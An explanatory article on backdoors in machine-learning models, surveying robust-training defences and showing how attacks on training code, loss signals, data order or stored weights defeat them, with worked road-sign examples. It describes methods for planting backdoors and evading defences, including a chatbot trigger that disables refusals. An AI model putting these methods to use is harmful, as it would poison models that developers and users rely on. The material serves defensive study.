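# Why robust training on untrusted data does not stop attacks on the training process

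## What is a backdoor, and who can plant one?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a feature chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. The trigger can be a few coloured pixels in the corner of an image, a pair of black-framed glasses on a face, or a phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace neural-network backdoors back to 2013 and the surge of research on them to 2017. By 2019 two American government research bodies, the Army Research Office and IARPA, were looking for ways to detect backdoors under a programme named TrojAI.

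The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to slip altered examples into the training data. Many developers collect data from strangers, and concern about this attack has led to defences called robust training algorithms, which aim to produce a clean model even when some of the examples are bad. But a model also depends on the program that trained it, the machine that ran the program and several other things, and an attacker may be able to tamper with any of them.

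### A small example

Suppose a company trains a classifier to name road signs in photographs. It gathers 10,000 labelled photographs from the web, 100 of which come from an attacker. Each of those 100 shows an ordinary sign with a small yellow square stuck on it and is falsely labelled "speed limit". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines the poisoning ratio as the share of bad examples in the whole training set, which here is 100/10,000, or 0.01.

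After training, the company tests the model on 1,000 new photographs, 100 for each of ten kinds of sign, none with a yellow square. The model names 960 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. An honestly trained model would have scored about the same, and the company sees no reason for alarm. The attacker then pastes the yellow square onto each of the 900 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs and counts how often the model answers "speed limit". If it does so 880 times, the attack success rate is 880/900, or about 98%.

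Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of this second test. A clean model would label most of the 100 speed-limit signs "speed limit" with or without a yellow square, so if the attacker counted them, the attack would appear to succeed nearly 10% of the time even on a model without a backdoor.

A successful backdoor therefore needs both clean accuracy close to that of an honest model and a high attack success rate. Early experiments achieved both easily. Guo and colleagues report that in their 2017 BadNets attack, they put a pixel pattern on handwritten digits, labelled a marked 7 as a 1, and poisoned a tenth of the data. The attack success rate passed 99%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.17%. Another attack that year used black-framed glasses as the trigger for a face recognition model, and succeeded more than 90% of the time with roughly one in ten thousand training examples poisoned.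 These experiments used small image benchmarks, so they do not settle how much bad data an attacker would need against a large modern model. They do show that the amount can be tiny, and that measuring accuracy on held-out examples, the usual way to test a model, cannot reveal a backdoor if none of those examples carries the trigger.

The attacker in the example risked detection, because anyone who looked through the photographs might have noticed a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this risk by adding only the trigger to photographs that show the target class and keeping their true labels. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

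Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong output. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the finished model already has, and the attacker must usually compute a new alteration for each input. To plant a backdoor, an attacker creates the weakness before the model is finished and can choose almost any trigger, which then works on many inputs.

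### One training step

Training begins with a network that has a particular architecture, or arrangement of layers and connections. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values or are copied from an earlier model. The training program then repeats a short cycle many thousands of times.

It draws a batch of examples, say 128 photographs. With a poisoning ratio of 0.01, the average batch holds one or two bad ones. The program runs the photographs through the network, which gives a probability for each kind of sign, and computes the loss: a number that is large when the network gives the supplied label a low probability. Next it computes the gradient, which records, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, for plain gradient descent,

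$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x),\,y\big)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at step $k$, $B_k$ for the batch, $f_{\theta_k}(x)$ for the network's output on photograph $x$, $y$ for the label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

This cycle also creates the backdoor. At first the network gives "speed limit" a low probability on a stop sign with a yellow square, so the loss on that photograph is high, and a step against the loss gradient adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The 100 bad photographs show different signs but all contain the square, so linking the square to "speed limit" lowers the loss on all of them. Meanwhile, the gradients from the 9,900 clean photographs counteract changes that would make the model worse on ordinary signs. Each step has little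 effect, but one pass through the data takes 79 steps, and after fifty passes each bad photograph has contributed to fifty steps.

Guo and colleagues write the total loss as a sum over clean examples plus a sum over poisoned ones. But the training program computes a single sum over all the examples, using the same loss function an honest trainer would use on clean data, and nothing in the program marks which examples are poisoned.

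The cycle also shows how many things go into a finished model:

| Input | Its part in the run |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The examples and labels that fill the batches |
| Code | The program that carries out the cycle, with its settings and the libraries it calls |
| Loss | The number that training drives down |
| Randomness | The random draws behind shuffling, random starting weights and any noise in training |
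| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when each comes up |
| Architecture | The layers and connections to which the weights belong |
| Starting weights | The values before the first step |
| Hardware | The processors and memory that do the arithmetic |
| Storage of the result | The file holding the final weights, and every copy of it up to the moment of use |

The rows overlap. For example, the loss is a piece of code, and the random draws usually fix the data order. The table lists them separately because an attacker may be able to reach one and not another. Everything in the table except the dataset makes up the training process. If $D$ is the dataset and $P$ is the training process, the finished model is some function $T(D, P)$, so a developer who checks only $D$, however carefully, leaves $P$ unchecked.

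Much of $P$, like the data, comes from outside the developer's organization. Gao and colleagues point out that common frameworks such as TensorFlow and Torch depend on third-party packages that are hard to audit. Starting weights often come from outside as well. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes training from scratch, which begins with random weights, from fine-tuning, in which the user typically downloads a trained model from an untrusted source and adapts it.

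### What the attacker can reach

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can see and change, and what the defender controls. A claim that a defence works means little without one. Cinà and colleagues describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. In the road-sign example, the attacker wants signs with a yellow square to be read as speed limits, may know only which websites the company copies, and can control 100 photographs. An attacker with a different capability poses a different problem. For example, an employee who can edit the loss function may not need to touch any photographs.

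The defender's half of the statement matters as much, though authors often pass over it quickly. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that, for defences that work during training, the defender fully controls the training process, including the objective and the optimisation algorithm.

Guo and colleagues use three characters to explain the standard division of attacks by how much control the attacker has. Eve is the attacker, Alice trains the model and Bob uses it. Under what they call full control, Eve trains the model herself, perhaps because Bob lacked the computing power and hired her. She can poison the data, change the labels, choose the training settings and write a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to plant. Bob can examine the finished model or watch its inputs, but he has no control over the training. Under partial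 control, Alice trains the model honestly, and Eve can interfere only with data collection and sometimes with the labels. Alice can then search the dataset for bad examples and remove them, which Bob cannot do when Eve runs the training. The attacker's level of control therefore determines which defences are available.

The division is clear but coarse. Partial control here means control of the data only, so an attacker who tampers with one library that Alice uses and then goes away has no obvious place in it. Wu and colleagues use a similar term, "partially training controllable", differently, for attacks in federated learning, where many participants train one model together and some may be hostile. Guo and colleagues also set aside attacks that directly change the weights or the architecture, which they consider inflexible and of limited interest.

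A finer list comes from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives six capabilities for attackers of predictive models such as classifiers:

- training data control: inserting or modifying training examples;
- model control: changing the model's parameters;
- testing data control: altering the inputs that the model receives in use;
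- label limit: in effect a restriction, under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples;
- source code control: modifying the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and third-party libraries;
- query access: submitting inputs and reading the answers.

In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker controls training data to plant the backdoor and testing data to present the trigger later. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker can plant one through source code control, particularly when the victim has outsourced the training. None of the six definitions mentions hardware or data order, although someone who controls the code could change the order. Source code control is also relevant to generative AI, the class that includes chatbots, even though their separate list for that class has no entry for it. Programs train language models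 too, and they also warn that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the software supply chain, such as reliance on third-party dependencies.

Gao and colleagues sort attacks by point of entry: tampered code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, and changes to the weights after deployment. Their discussion of code shows that tampering with the training process doesn't always take a more privileged attacker than tampering with the data. Someone who poisons a public framework needs no access to any victim's data or architecture. Of the six, this attack requires the least access and could affect the most victims.

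Researchers disagree about which attacker deserves attention. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) says the literature most often assumes that the attacker controls the training process. It rejects this assumption as unrealistic, arguing that few companies outsource training and that a provider caught cheating would ruin its reputation. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) says the commonly used model is an attacker who controls only the data. Part of the disagreement goes back to the BadNets paper, which the 2023 paper cites for the data-only attacker and Cinà and colleagues credit with introducing the malicious trainer. Some researchers study both attackers. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), the attacker first controls the training and then, in a further experiment, only poisons the data.

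Concern for reputation gives a hired trainer some reason not to plant a backdoor, but it is much less likely to deter an anonymous contributor to an open-source package or an intruder in the company's own systems. In *Mithridates* (2023), a paper on auditing training pipelines, the attacker's effort grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised, because adding more bad examples may require more accounts and more evasion of moderators. Editing the training code doesn't take extra effort for each example, since one changed line can affect every batch.

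### Poisoning, backdoors and other loose words

Researchers use the terms for these attacks inconsistently, which obscures the distinction between attackers who control the training process and those who only supply data. Cinà and colleagues use "data poisoning" to include cases where the attacker gains some control over the learning process. Gao and colleagues use it in an older sense, for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and so treat backdoors as a separate kind of attack. One entry in the NIST glossary defines model poisoning as modifying the training process, while another limits it to control of the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. Yet the incidents they list, including the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and attempts to poison Gmail's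 spam filter, involved outsiders who only submitted data.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are also ambiguous. They can describe how much the attacker knows about the system or how much of the model the defender can inspect, so readers have to check which the author means.

From here on, data poisoning means adding or altering training examples while leaving every other part of training unchanged. A training-process attack tampers with anything else in the table above, whether or not the attacker also changes the data. Code poisoning is a training-process attack made by altering the training software. A backdoor is the hidden behaviour in the finished model, however it got there. Either kind of attack can make the same yellow square produce the same wrong answer, so you can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the attacker tampered with the data or the process.

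## How does robust training get a clean model from a poisoned dataset?

Robust training algorithms change the way a model learns from its data. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the number of bad examples, and may not know whether anyone has attacked. Anti-Backdoor Learning finds examples that the network learns unusually fast and trains the network to forget them. Decoupling-based defence withholds the labels during the early part of training. Deep Partition Aggregation trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, which limits how many votes a few bad examples can sway. These methods date from 2020 to 2022 and are still clear examples of robust training, though some of their results have not held up well in later tests.

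### Forgetting what the network learns too fast

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) first poisoned 10% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. They tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. Under every attack, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs, or passes through the data. Under six of the nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

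A trigger gives the network a shortcut. A network needs many varied examples to learn to tell cats from dogs, but it easily learns a fixed patch of pixels that always comes with the same label. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily get around this by making the trigger harder to learn, because it would then work less often or need more poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly only on average, so some keep a high loss and are not deleted, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss. Their method therefore first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, then removes the backdoor that the network has learned in the meantime.

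The first stage lasts 20 epochs and replaces the usual loss $\ell$ on each example with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

While an example's loss is above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the algorithm reverses the gradient step for that example, which pushes its loss back up. This keeps most clean images near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that many of them still get well below it. At the end of the stage, the algorithm sorts the training set by loss and sets aside the lowest 1%, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. With the threshold at zero, which amounts to ordinary training, this selection picked out poisoned images poorly.

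In the second stage, which takes up the other 80 epochs, the algorithm lowers the loss on the 49,500 remaining images and raises it on the 500 suspects:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{remaining}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{suspects}}[\ell]$$

If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images, at least 4,500 are still in the supposedly clean part. The method still works because nearly all backdoor attacks tie the trigger to a single class. Training the network not to assign that class to a few hundred triggered images weakens the link for the rest. Discarding the suspected images works less well. In one comparison, Li and colleagues discarded as much as 20% of the data and retrained from scratch on the remainder. The BadNets attack still succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 3% under their own method.

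The average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. For five attacks on a set of German road signs, it fell from 99.4% to 7.3%, and for four attacks on part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it fell from 99.6% to 6.0%. Some attacks still had success rates well above these averages. Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole photograph, succeeded 25% of the time on the road signs, and another attack succeeded 30% of the time on CIFAR-10.

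Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than for the undefended poisoned models but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. The abstract's claim that the method matches training on purely clean data is therefore somewhat overstated. When the dataset was clean, the method still set aside and unlearned 500 clean images, but this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

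The method also limited attacks when half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, with four attacks succeeding between 5% and 27% of the time. With 70% poisoned, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time, though Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train on such a dataset.

In all these experiments, the attacker prepares the poisoned examples in advance and gets them into the dataset, while the defender has "full control over the training process". The defence is a modified loss and a schedule for applying it, so it can work only if the training program uses both.

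### Learning the images before the labels

An image classifier has a backbone, a long series of layers that turns a photograph into a list of numbers called its features, and a few final layers that turn those features into a label. Ordinary training adjusts both parts together. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. When the researchers trained the backbone without labels, the same images landed near others of their true class. In the road-sign example, a stop sign with a yellow square would then have features close to those of other stop signs.

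Their defence uses this difference in three steps:

1. Remove every label and train the backbone on the images alone. The method they chose, SimCLR, makes random distortions of each photograph and trains the network to give similar features to different versions of the same one. False labels have no influence at this point, and the distortions also damage the trigger.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the final layers on all the images with their labels. Then rank the images by loss and treat the half with the lowest loss as credible.
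3. Throw away the labels of the other half but keep the images. Fine-tune the whole network on both halves with a semi-supervised method, one that can learn from labelled and unlabelled images together.

A low loss here marks an image as trustworthy, whereas in Anti-Backdoor Learning it marks an image as suspect. The difference comes from the backbone. In ordinary training, the network can learn to detect the yellow square, which makes the false label "speed limit" easy to fit. A frozen backbone trained without labels gives the stop sign much the same features with or without the square, so the final layers can't easily fit a label that conflicts with those features. Huang and colleagues don't need to sort the images perfectly either, as long as the credible half contains very few poisoned ones.

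They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against four attacks. Blended is the same kind of attack as Blend, WaNet warps the image slightly, and the label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 0.96% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
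| Blended | 5% | 98.3% | 1.73% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.6% | 0.39% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Label-consistent | 2.5% | 99.3% | 0.01% | 94.9% | 89.7% |

The attacks almost stopped working, and clean accuracy fell by two to five points. Huang and colleagues also tried the first three attacks on part of ImageNet, where success rates fell below 0.5% and accuracy hardly changed. The defence still worked on CIFAR-10 when they raised the poisoning rate to 20%.

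Huang and colleagues removed individual steps to see what each contributes. When they replaced the label-free backbone with an ordinary one and kept everything else, BadNets went back to succeeding 100% of the time. When they kept the label-free backbone but stopped after training the final layers, BadNets succeeded only 5% of the time, but clean accuracy was just 82%. Label-free learning therefore provides most of the protection against the backdoor, and fine-tuning recovers the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone.

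Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can modify the training set in any way but can't change other training components, such as the model's structure or the loss. They exclude attacks that change those components, including existing attacks on self-supervised and semi-supervised learning that need control of the loss.

The same assumption limits Huang and colleagues' test of an attacker who knows about the defence. They acknowledge that the most straightforward attack would manipulate the label-free stage so that poisoned images cluster together again, but exclude it because their threat model doesn't allow it. Instead, they gave the attacker the whole clean dataset and let it optimise a trigger as large as the image. That attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it. They think the optimised trigger failed because the defender's network began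 from different random weights and changed further during training. If they are right, the result depended partly on the starting weights, which are part of the training process that the attacker was not allowed to change.

### Taking a vote

The two methods above worked against the attacks their designers tried, but a cleverer attack might still defeat them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) aimed for a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction, whatever the poisoned examples look like.

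Their algorithm assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups using a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the example. For images, they added up the pixel values. The algorithm then trains a separate model on each group, and a new image gets the label that most models vote for. Because the hash depends only on the example, adding or deleting one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one model's vote.

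Suppose 250 models classify a photograph of a stop sign, and 160 vote "stop" while 90 vote "speed limit". The attacker does best by making "stop" voters switch to "speed limit", since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. After 34 switches the count is 126 to 124, and "stop" still wins. After 35 it is 125 to 125. The algorithm breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower class number, so "stop" survives at most 35 switches if its class number is lower, and at most 34 if it is higher.

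In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the certificate is

$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}(x)+\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_{c'}$ is the number of votes for a rival class $c'$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ gives the rival an extra vote if it would win a tie.

Levine and Feizi's certificate is a number of insertions and deletions. Altering an existing photograph can change its hash and move it to another group, which affects two models, so they count an alteration as two changes. A certificate of 34 or 35 therefore covers only 17 altered photographs. In the road-sign example, the attacker contributed 100 new photographs, far more than such a certificate covers. The attack might still fail against the vote, but the certificate would not guarantee that.

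The proof applies to backdoors because it covers any input, including one with a trigger. If the votes on a stop sign with a yellow square are 160 to 90 for "stop", an attacker can't change the answer by adding 34 poisoned examples. The defender can compute the certificate without the clean data. The theorem holds for any starting dataset, so a certificate computed on a poisoned dataset guarantees that training on the clean version would give the same answer, provided the two differ by no more than the certified number of changes.

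A voting defence may still give the wrong answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 study of such defences, counts backdoors as covered only on the explicit assumption that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

The main drawback is that each model sees very little data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 make the trade-off plain:

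| Number of models | Training images per model (average) | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. With 1,000 models there is no median certificate, because the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack. Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half their number, but it also makes each model less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain. The 160 to 90 vote therefore has a much wider margin than a typical vote with 250 models.

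Certificates are larger on easier datasets. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, 3,000 models reached a median certificate of 509 with 93.4% accuracy. On German road signs, 50 models reached a median certificate of 20 with 89.2% accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, even a certificate of nine is well below the 50 or 100 poisoned images that Li and colleagues report are enough for some attacks.

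Levine and Feizi obtained much larger numbers with a variant that defends against attackers who can only change labels. In this variant, every model learns from all the images, and only the labels are divided among the models. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 90.3% accurate and the median certificate rose to 124 changed labels. But the guarantee depends on the images being trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who puts yellow squares on them.

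*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method, Finite Aggregation, which improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several models. Large further gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods already come within a constant factor of that limit, as long as their individual models learn as efficiently as possible from small amounts of data.

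The proof also requires each model to depend only on the examples in its group, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed, the number that determines every random draw. They treat the learning algorithm as fixed too, so the certificate no longer holds if someone alters the training code.

### What later tests found

Later tests of Anti-Backdoor Learning under other conditions have had mixed results. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it against five attacks on four image datasets, with 5% of the data poisoned. The average attack success rate after the defence was 19% on CIFAR-100, 29% on CIFAR-10, 56% on Tiny ImageNet and 60% on Imagenette, a small extract from ImageNet. One attack, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class, succeeded 0.09% of the time in the original CIFAR-10 experiments and 48% of the time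 in the new ones.

The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Pu and colleagues used a different network and set the loss threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the choice of settings may account for some of the gap. They argue that this dependence on settings is itself a weakness, since a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose settings to suit it. Their method trains a model that has the backdoor but is bad at ordinary classification, then flags an image as poisoned if the model still predicts the label given in the dataset. In the same tests, no attack succeeded more than 2.7% of the time against this method, but it sometimes reduced accuracy substantially, from 94% to 70% on Imagenette. Like the earlier defences, it works only if the attacker can't interfere with training.

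The type of trigger explains some of the uneven results. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) trained ordinary models on poisoned data, then tried to change the models' answers with tiny adversarial alterations to the training images. The alterations worked on clean images but usually failed on images whose trigger was a small fixed patch, because the models linked the patch so strongly to its label. When the trigger was subtler and covered the whole image, the alterations worked as easily as on clean images, so the poisoned images were hard to separate from the clean ones.

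Zhao and Wressnegger therefore remove only the images that resist alteration. They retrain on the rest with adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right answer on altered inputs. In their experiments, this also suppressed the subtle triggers. They also assume that the defender fully controls the training procedure.

Researchers have also tried these methods outside image classification. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen existing defences to forecasting models, which predict future values of measurements such as traffic flow. They scored each training-phase defence from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. On traffic data, Anti-Backdoor Learning scored 0.49 against one attack and 0.51 against another. The loss was again the problem, because within a few epochs it was about the same on poisoned data as on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues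 suggest this happens because forecasting models predict continuous values from overlapping stretches of data. Whether the loss falls quickly on poisoned data therefore depends on the task as well as the attack.

Their own defence examines each measured variable separately and gradually expands a pool of data that looks reliable. It scored 0.87 and 0.81 without needing any data known to be clean. The best-performing older defences had a small set of clean data.

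A clean set is hard to obtain when the poisoned examples look normal. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. They also report that one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones was enough to make one detector do worse than chance.

Han and colleagues instead assume that an expert has checked a few examples and found some that are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they used 20 images known to be clean and two known to be poisoned. Their filter compares every other training image with these 22 and removes those that most resemble the poisoned ones. They tested it on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 1% of the training data. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time. Afterwards, they still succeeded 13%, 27%, 34% and 46% of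 the time.

Older filters did well against one of the four attacks but often failed against the others. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned images within each class, left one attack succeeding 89% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. A filter called FLARE cut the success rate of the three hardest attacks to about 10% or less, but the resulting models had only 46% to 55% accuracy on clean data. Han and colleagues didn't test Anti-Backdoor Learning or decoupling against these attacks, but their results show that in 2026 an attacker who controlled only 1% of the data could still defeat several published defences.

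### Why every defence needs an assumption about the data

These failures are partly due to the design of particular defences, but *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the more basic problem is that nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature without some knowledge of what natural data look like.

In one experiment, researchers pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Models trained on the result tended to classify other animals wearing hats as cats. The hat worked as a trigger even though every altered picture was a plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat. The researchers also found that a tennis ball acts as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering, because the dataset already links it strongly to one class. A defence that removed the hats because they act as triggers would also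 have to remove the tennis balls, along with many features that a model needs.

Every defence therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster, some that the trigger is small, and others that learning the poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. For example, Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the network learns the trigger unusually fast, and blending the trigger into the whole image weakens that signal.

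Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on examples with that feature, when one more such example joins the training set:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Here $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples contain it. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The models' outputs on images with the square rose steadily with the number of such images in training, while their outputs on clean images stayed flat.

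Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the attacker's trigger first. This is a fair point about detection, but it does little to help a company whose dataset contains a weaker trigger that still works.

Certified defenses also need an assumption. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, Deep Partition Aggregation works well only if a model can do its job using features that appear in many examples. They consider this unrealistic, since many useful features are rare and disappear from most groups when the data are split up. The number of poisoned examples can also be far too large for voting. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying expired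 internet domains that the dataset links to. Since $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ insertions, a defender would need at least 80,000 models to certify a single prediction against that many.

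## Why does the protection lapse when the attacker can touch the training process?

A robust training algorithm comes with a promise about datasets. Let $D$ be the clean dataset, $D'$ the dataset that the defender actually has, $d(D,D')$ the number of examples altered between them, and $A(D')$ the model that algorithm $A$ produces from $D'$. The promise then has the form

$$\text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D,D')\le r,\quad A(D')\ \text{behaves well.}$$

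The definition of behaving well depends on the algorithm. In Levine and Feizi's theorem about the 250-model vote, behaving well means giving a particular input the same answer as training on $D$ would have given, and $r$ comes from the margin of the vote. Anti-Backdoor Learning and decoupling have no such theorem, so they have no exact $r$.

The guarantee is strong because it holds for any images and labels the attacker chooses within the limit. But it covers only changes to the dataset and assumes that the training algorithm stays fixed.

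The user of a model has a file, $M$, and wants to know whether $M$ behaves well. To conclude that it does, the user needs the promise to hold, the dataset $D'$ to be within $r$ alterations of the clean one, and $M$ to equal $A(D')$, a premise that is easy to overlook. An attacker who poisons data tries to exceed $r$ or to find a weakness in the algorithm. An attack on the training process can make $M = A(D')$ false while the promise stays true and the dataset stays untouched, and the user can then conclude nothing about $M$ from the promise.

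In the earlier notation, the finished model is $T(D,P)$. The guarantee applies to $T(D',P_A)$, where $P_A$ is an honest run of the robust algorithm, but the user receives $T(D',P)$, where $P$ is whatever process actually took place. A better algorithm can't ensure that $P$ is $P_A$. If a new method raised $r$ from 17 altered photographs to 17,000, the user would still need a reason to believe that the method had produced the file.

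### How tampering breaks the link

An attacker can make $M = A(D')$ false in four ways: by not running the robust algorithm, by creating poisoned examples after the defender has screened the data, by falsifying the signals the algorithm relies on, or by changing or replacing the finished model.

The simplest attack is to skip the robust training algorithm. A hired trainer can run ordinary training on poisoned data and tell the customer, who never sees the training process, that they used the decoupling-based defence.

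Smaller changes can have much the same effect. Li and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against the BadNets attack. With the usual loss threshold of 0.5, every image they set aside was poisoned. With the threshold at zero, only 26% were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on part of ImageNet. An attacker could make that change by editing one number in a settings file.

The second stage is just as fragile. If someone changed the minus sign in its formula to a plus, the program would train the network to fit the suspected images instead of making it forget them. Because the formula averages the 500 suspects and the other 49,500 images separately, each suspect would count 99 times as much as any other image. The program would still run in two stages and look very much like the real defence.

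The attacker can also wait until the screening is over. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes altered loss code that creates triggered inputs during training while the stored data stay unchanged. A filter that examines the stored photographs would therefore find nothing wrong. Decoupling screens the data partway through training, so altered code could add mislabelled photographs with yellow squares to the credible half after the ranking. The final step also trains the backbone, so the network could again learn to detect the square.

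Falsified signals are a subtler problem because the robust algorithm may run exactly as written and still make the wrong decisions. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 and altered the code that reports each image's loss to Anti-Backdoor Learning. The code now reports a high loss for every image with a trigger, whatever the true value. The algorithm then isolates and unlearns 500 clean images, while all 5,000 poisoned images stay in the data it treats as clean. Decoupling treats a low loss as a sign that an image is clean, so an attacker facing that defense would report a low loss for the poisoned images instead.

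In an appendix, Li and colleagues accept that an attacker might get around their threshold by forcing the loss on poisoned images to stay high, but add that nobody had yet shown how to do so without manipulating the training procedure. An attacker who can manipulate that procedure does not face this difficulty.

The vote relies on a different signal, the hash that confines each example to one group. Altered code could copy a single poisoned photograph into every group regardless of its hash, where the photograph could influence every vote.

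Finally, an attacker may leave the training alone and change the resulting model. Even if the defender runs the right algorithm on acceptable data and gets a clean model, someone with access to the storage could alter its weights or replace the file. No training algorithm can prevent this, because the attack begins after training ends.

These cases call for different checks. An auditor who confirms that the right program started still doesn't know what examples it created in memory. Even with a complete record of an honest run, the auditor must separately check that the file in use came from that run.

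### One program behind 250 votes

All 250 training runs behind the vote can use the same code. In the road-sign example, an attacker could alter the shared loss code so that, for every photograph in a batch, the program also makes a copy with a yellow square, labels it "speed limit" and includes it in the loss. Each model could then learn the backdoor from the roughly 40 photographs it gets out of the 10,000.

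After honest training, the vote on a stop sign with a yellow square was 160 to 90 for "stop". With the altered code, it could be 250 to 0 for "speed limit". The attacker can change the answer this way without adding, deleting or changing a photograph in the stored dataset, so $d(D,D')=0$, which is within the 34 or 35 insertions and deletions that the certificate covered. The theorem is still true, but it applies to the ensemble produced by honest training, which the company doesn't have.

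The company might even feel safer than before, because it calculates certificates from the votes. A vote of 250 to 0 gives a certificate of 124 or 125, depending on the tie-break, which is the largest possible with 250 models. The wrong answer would therefore have a much larger certificate than the right one had.

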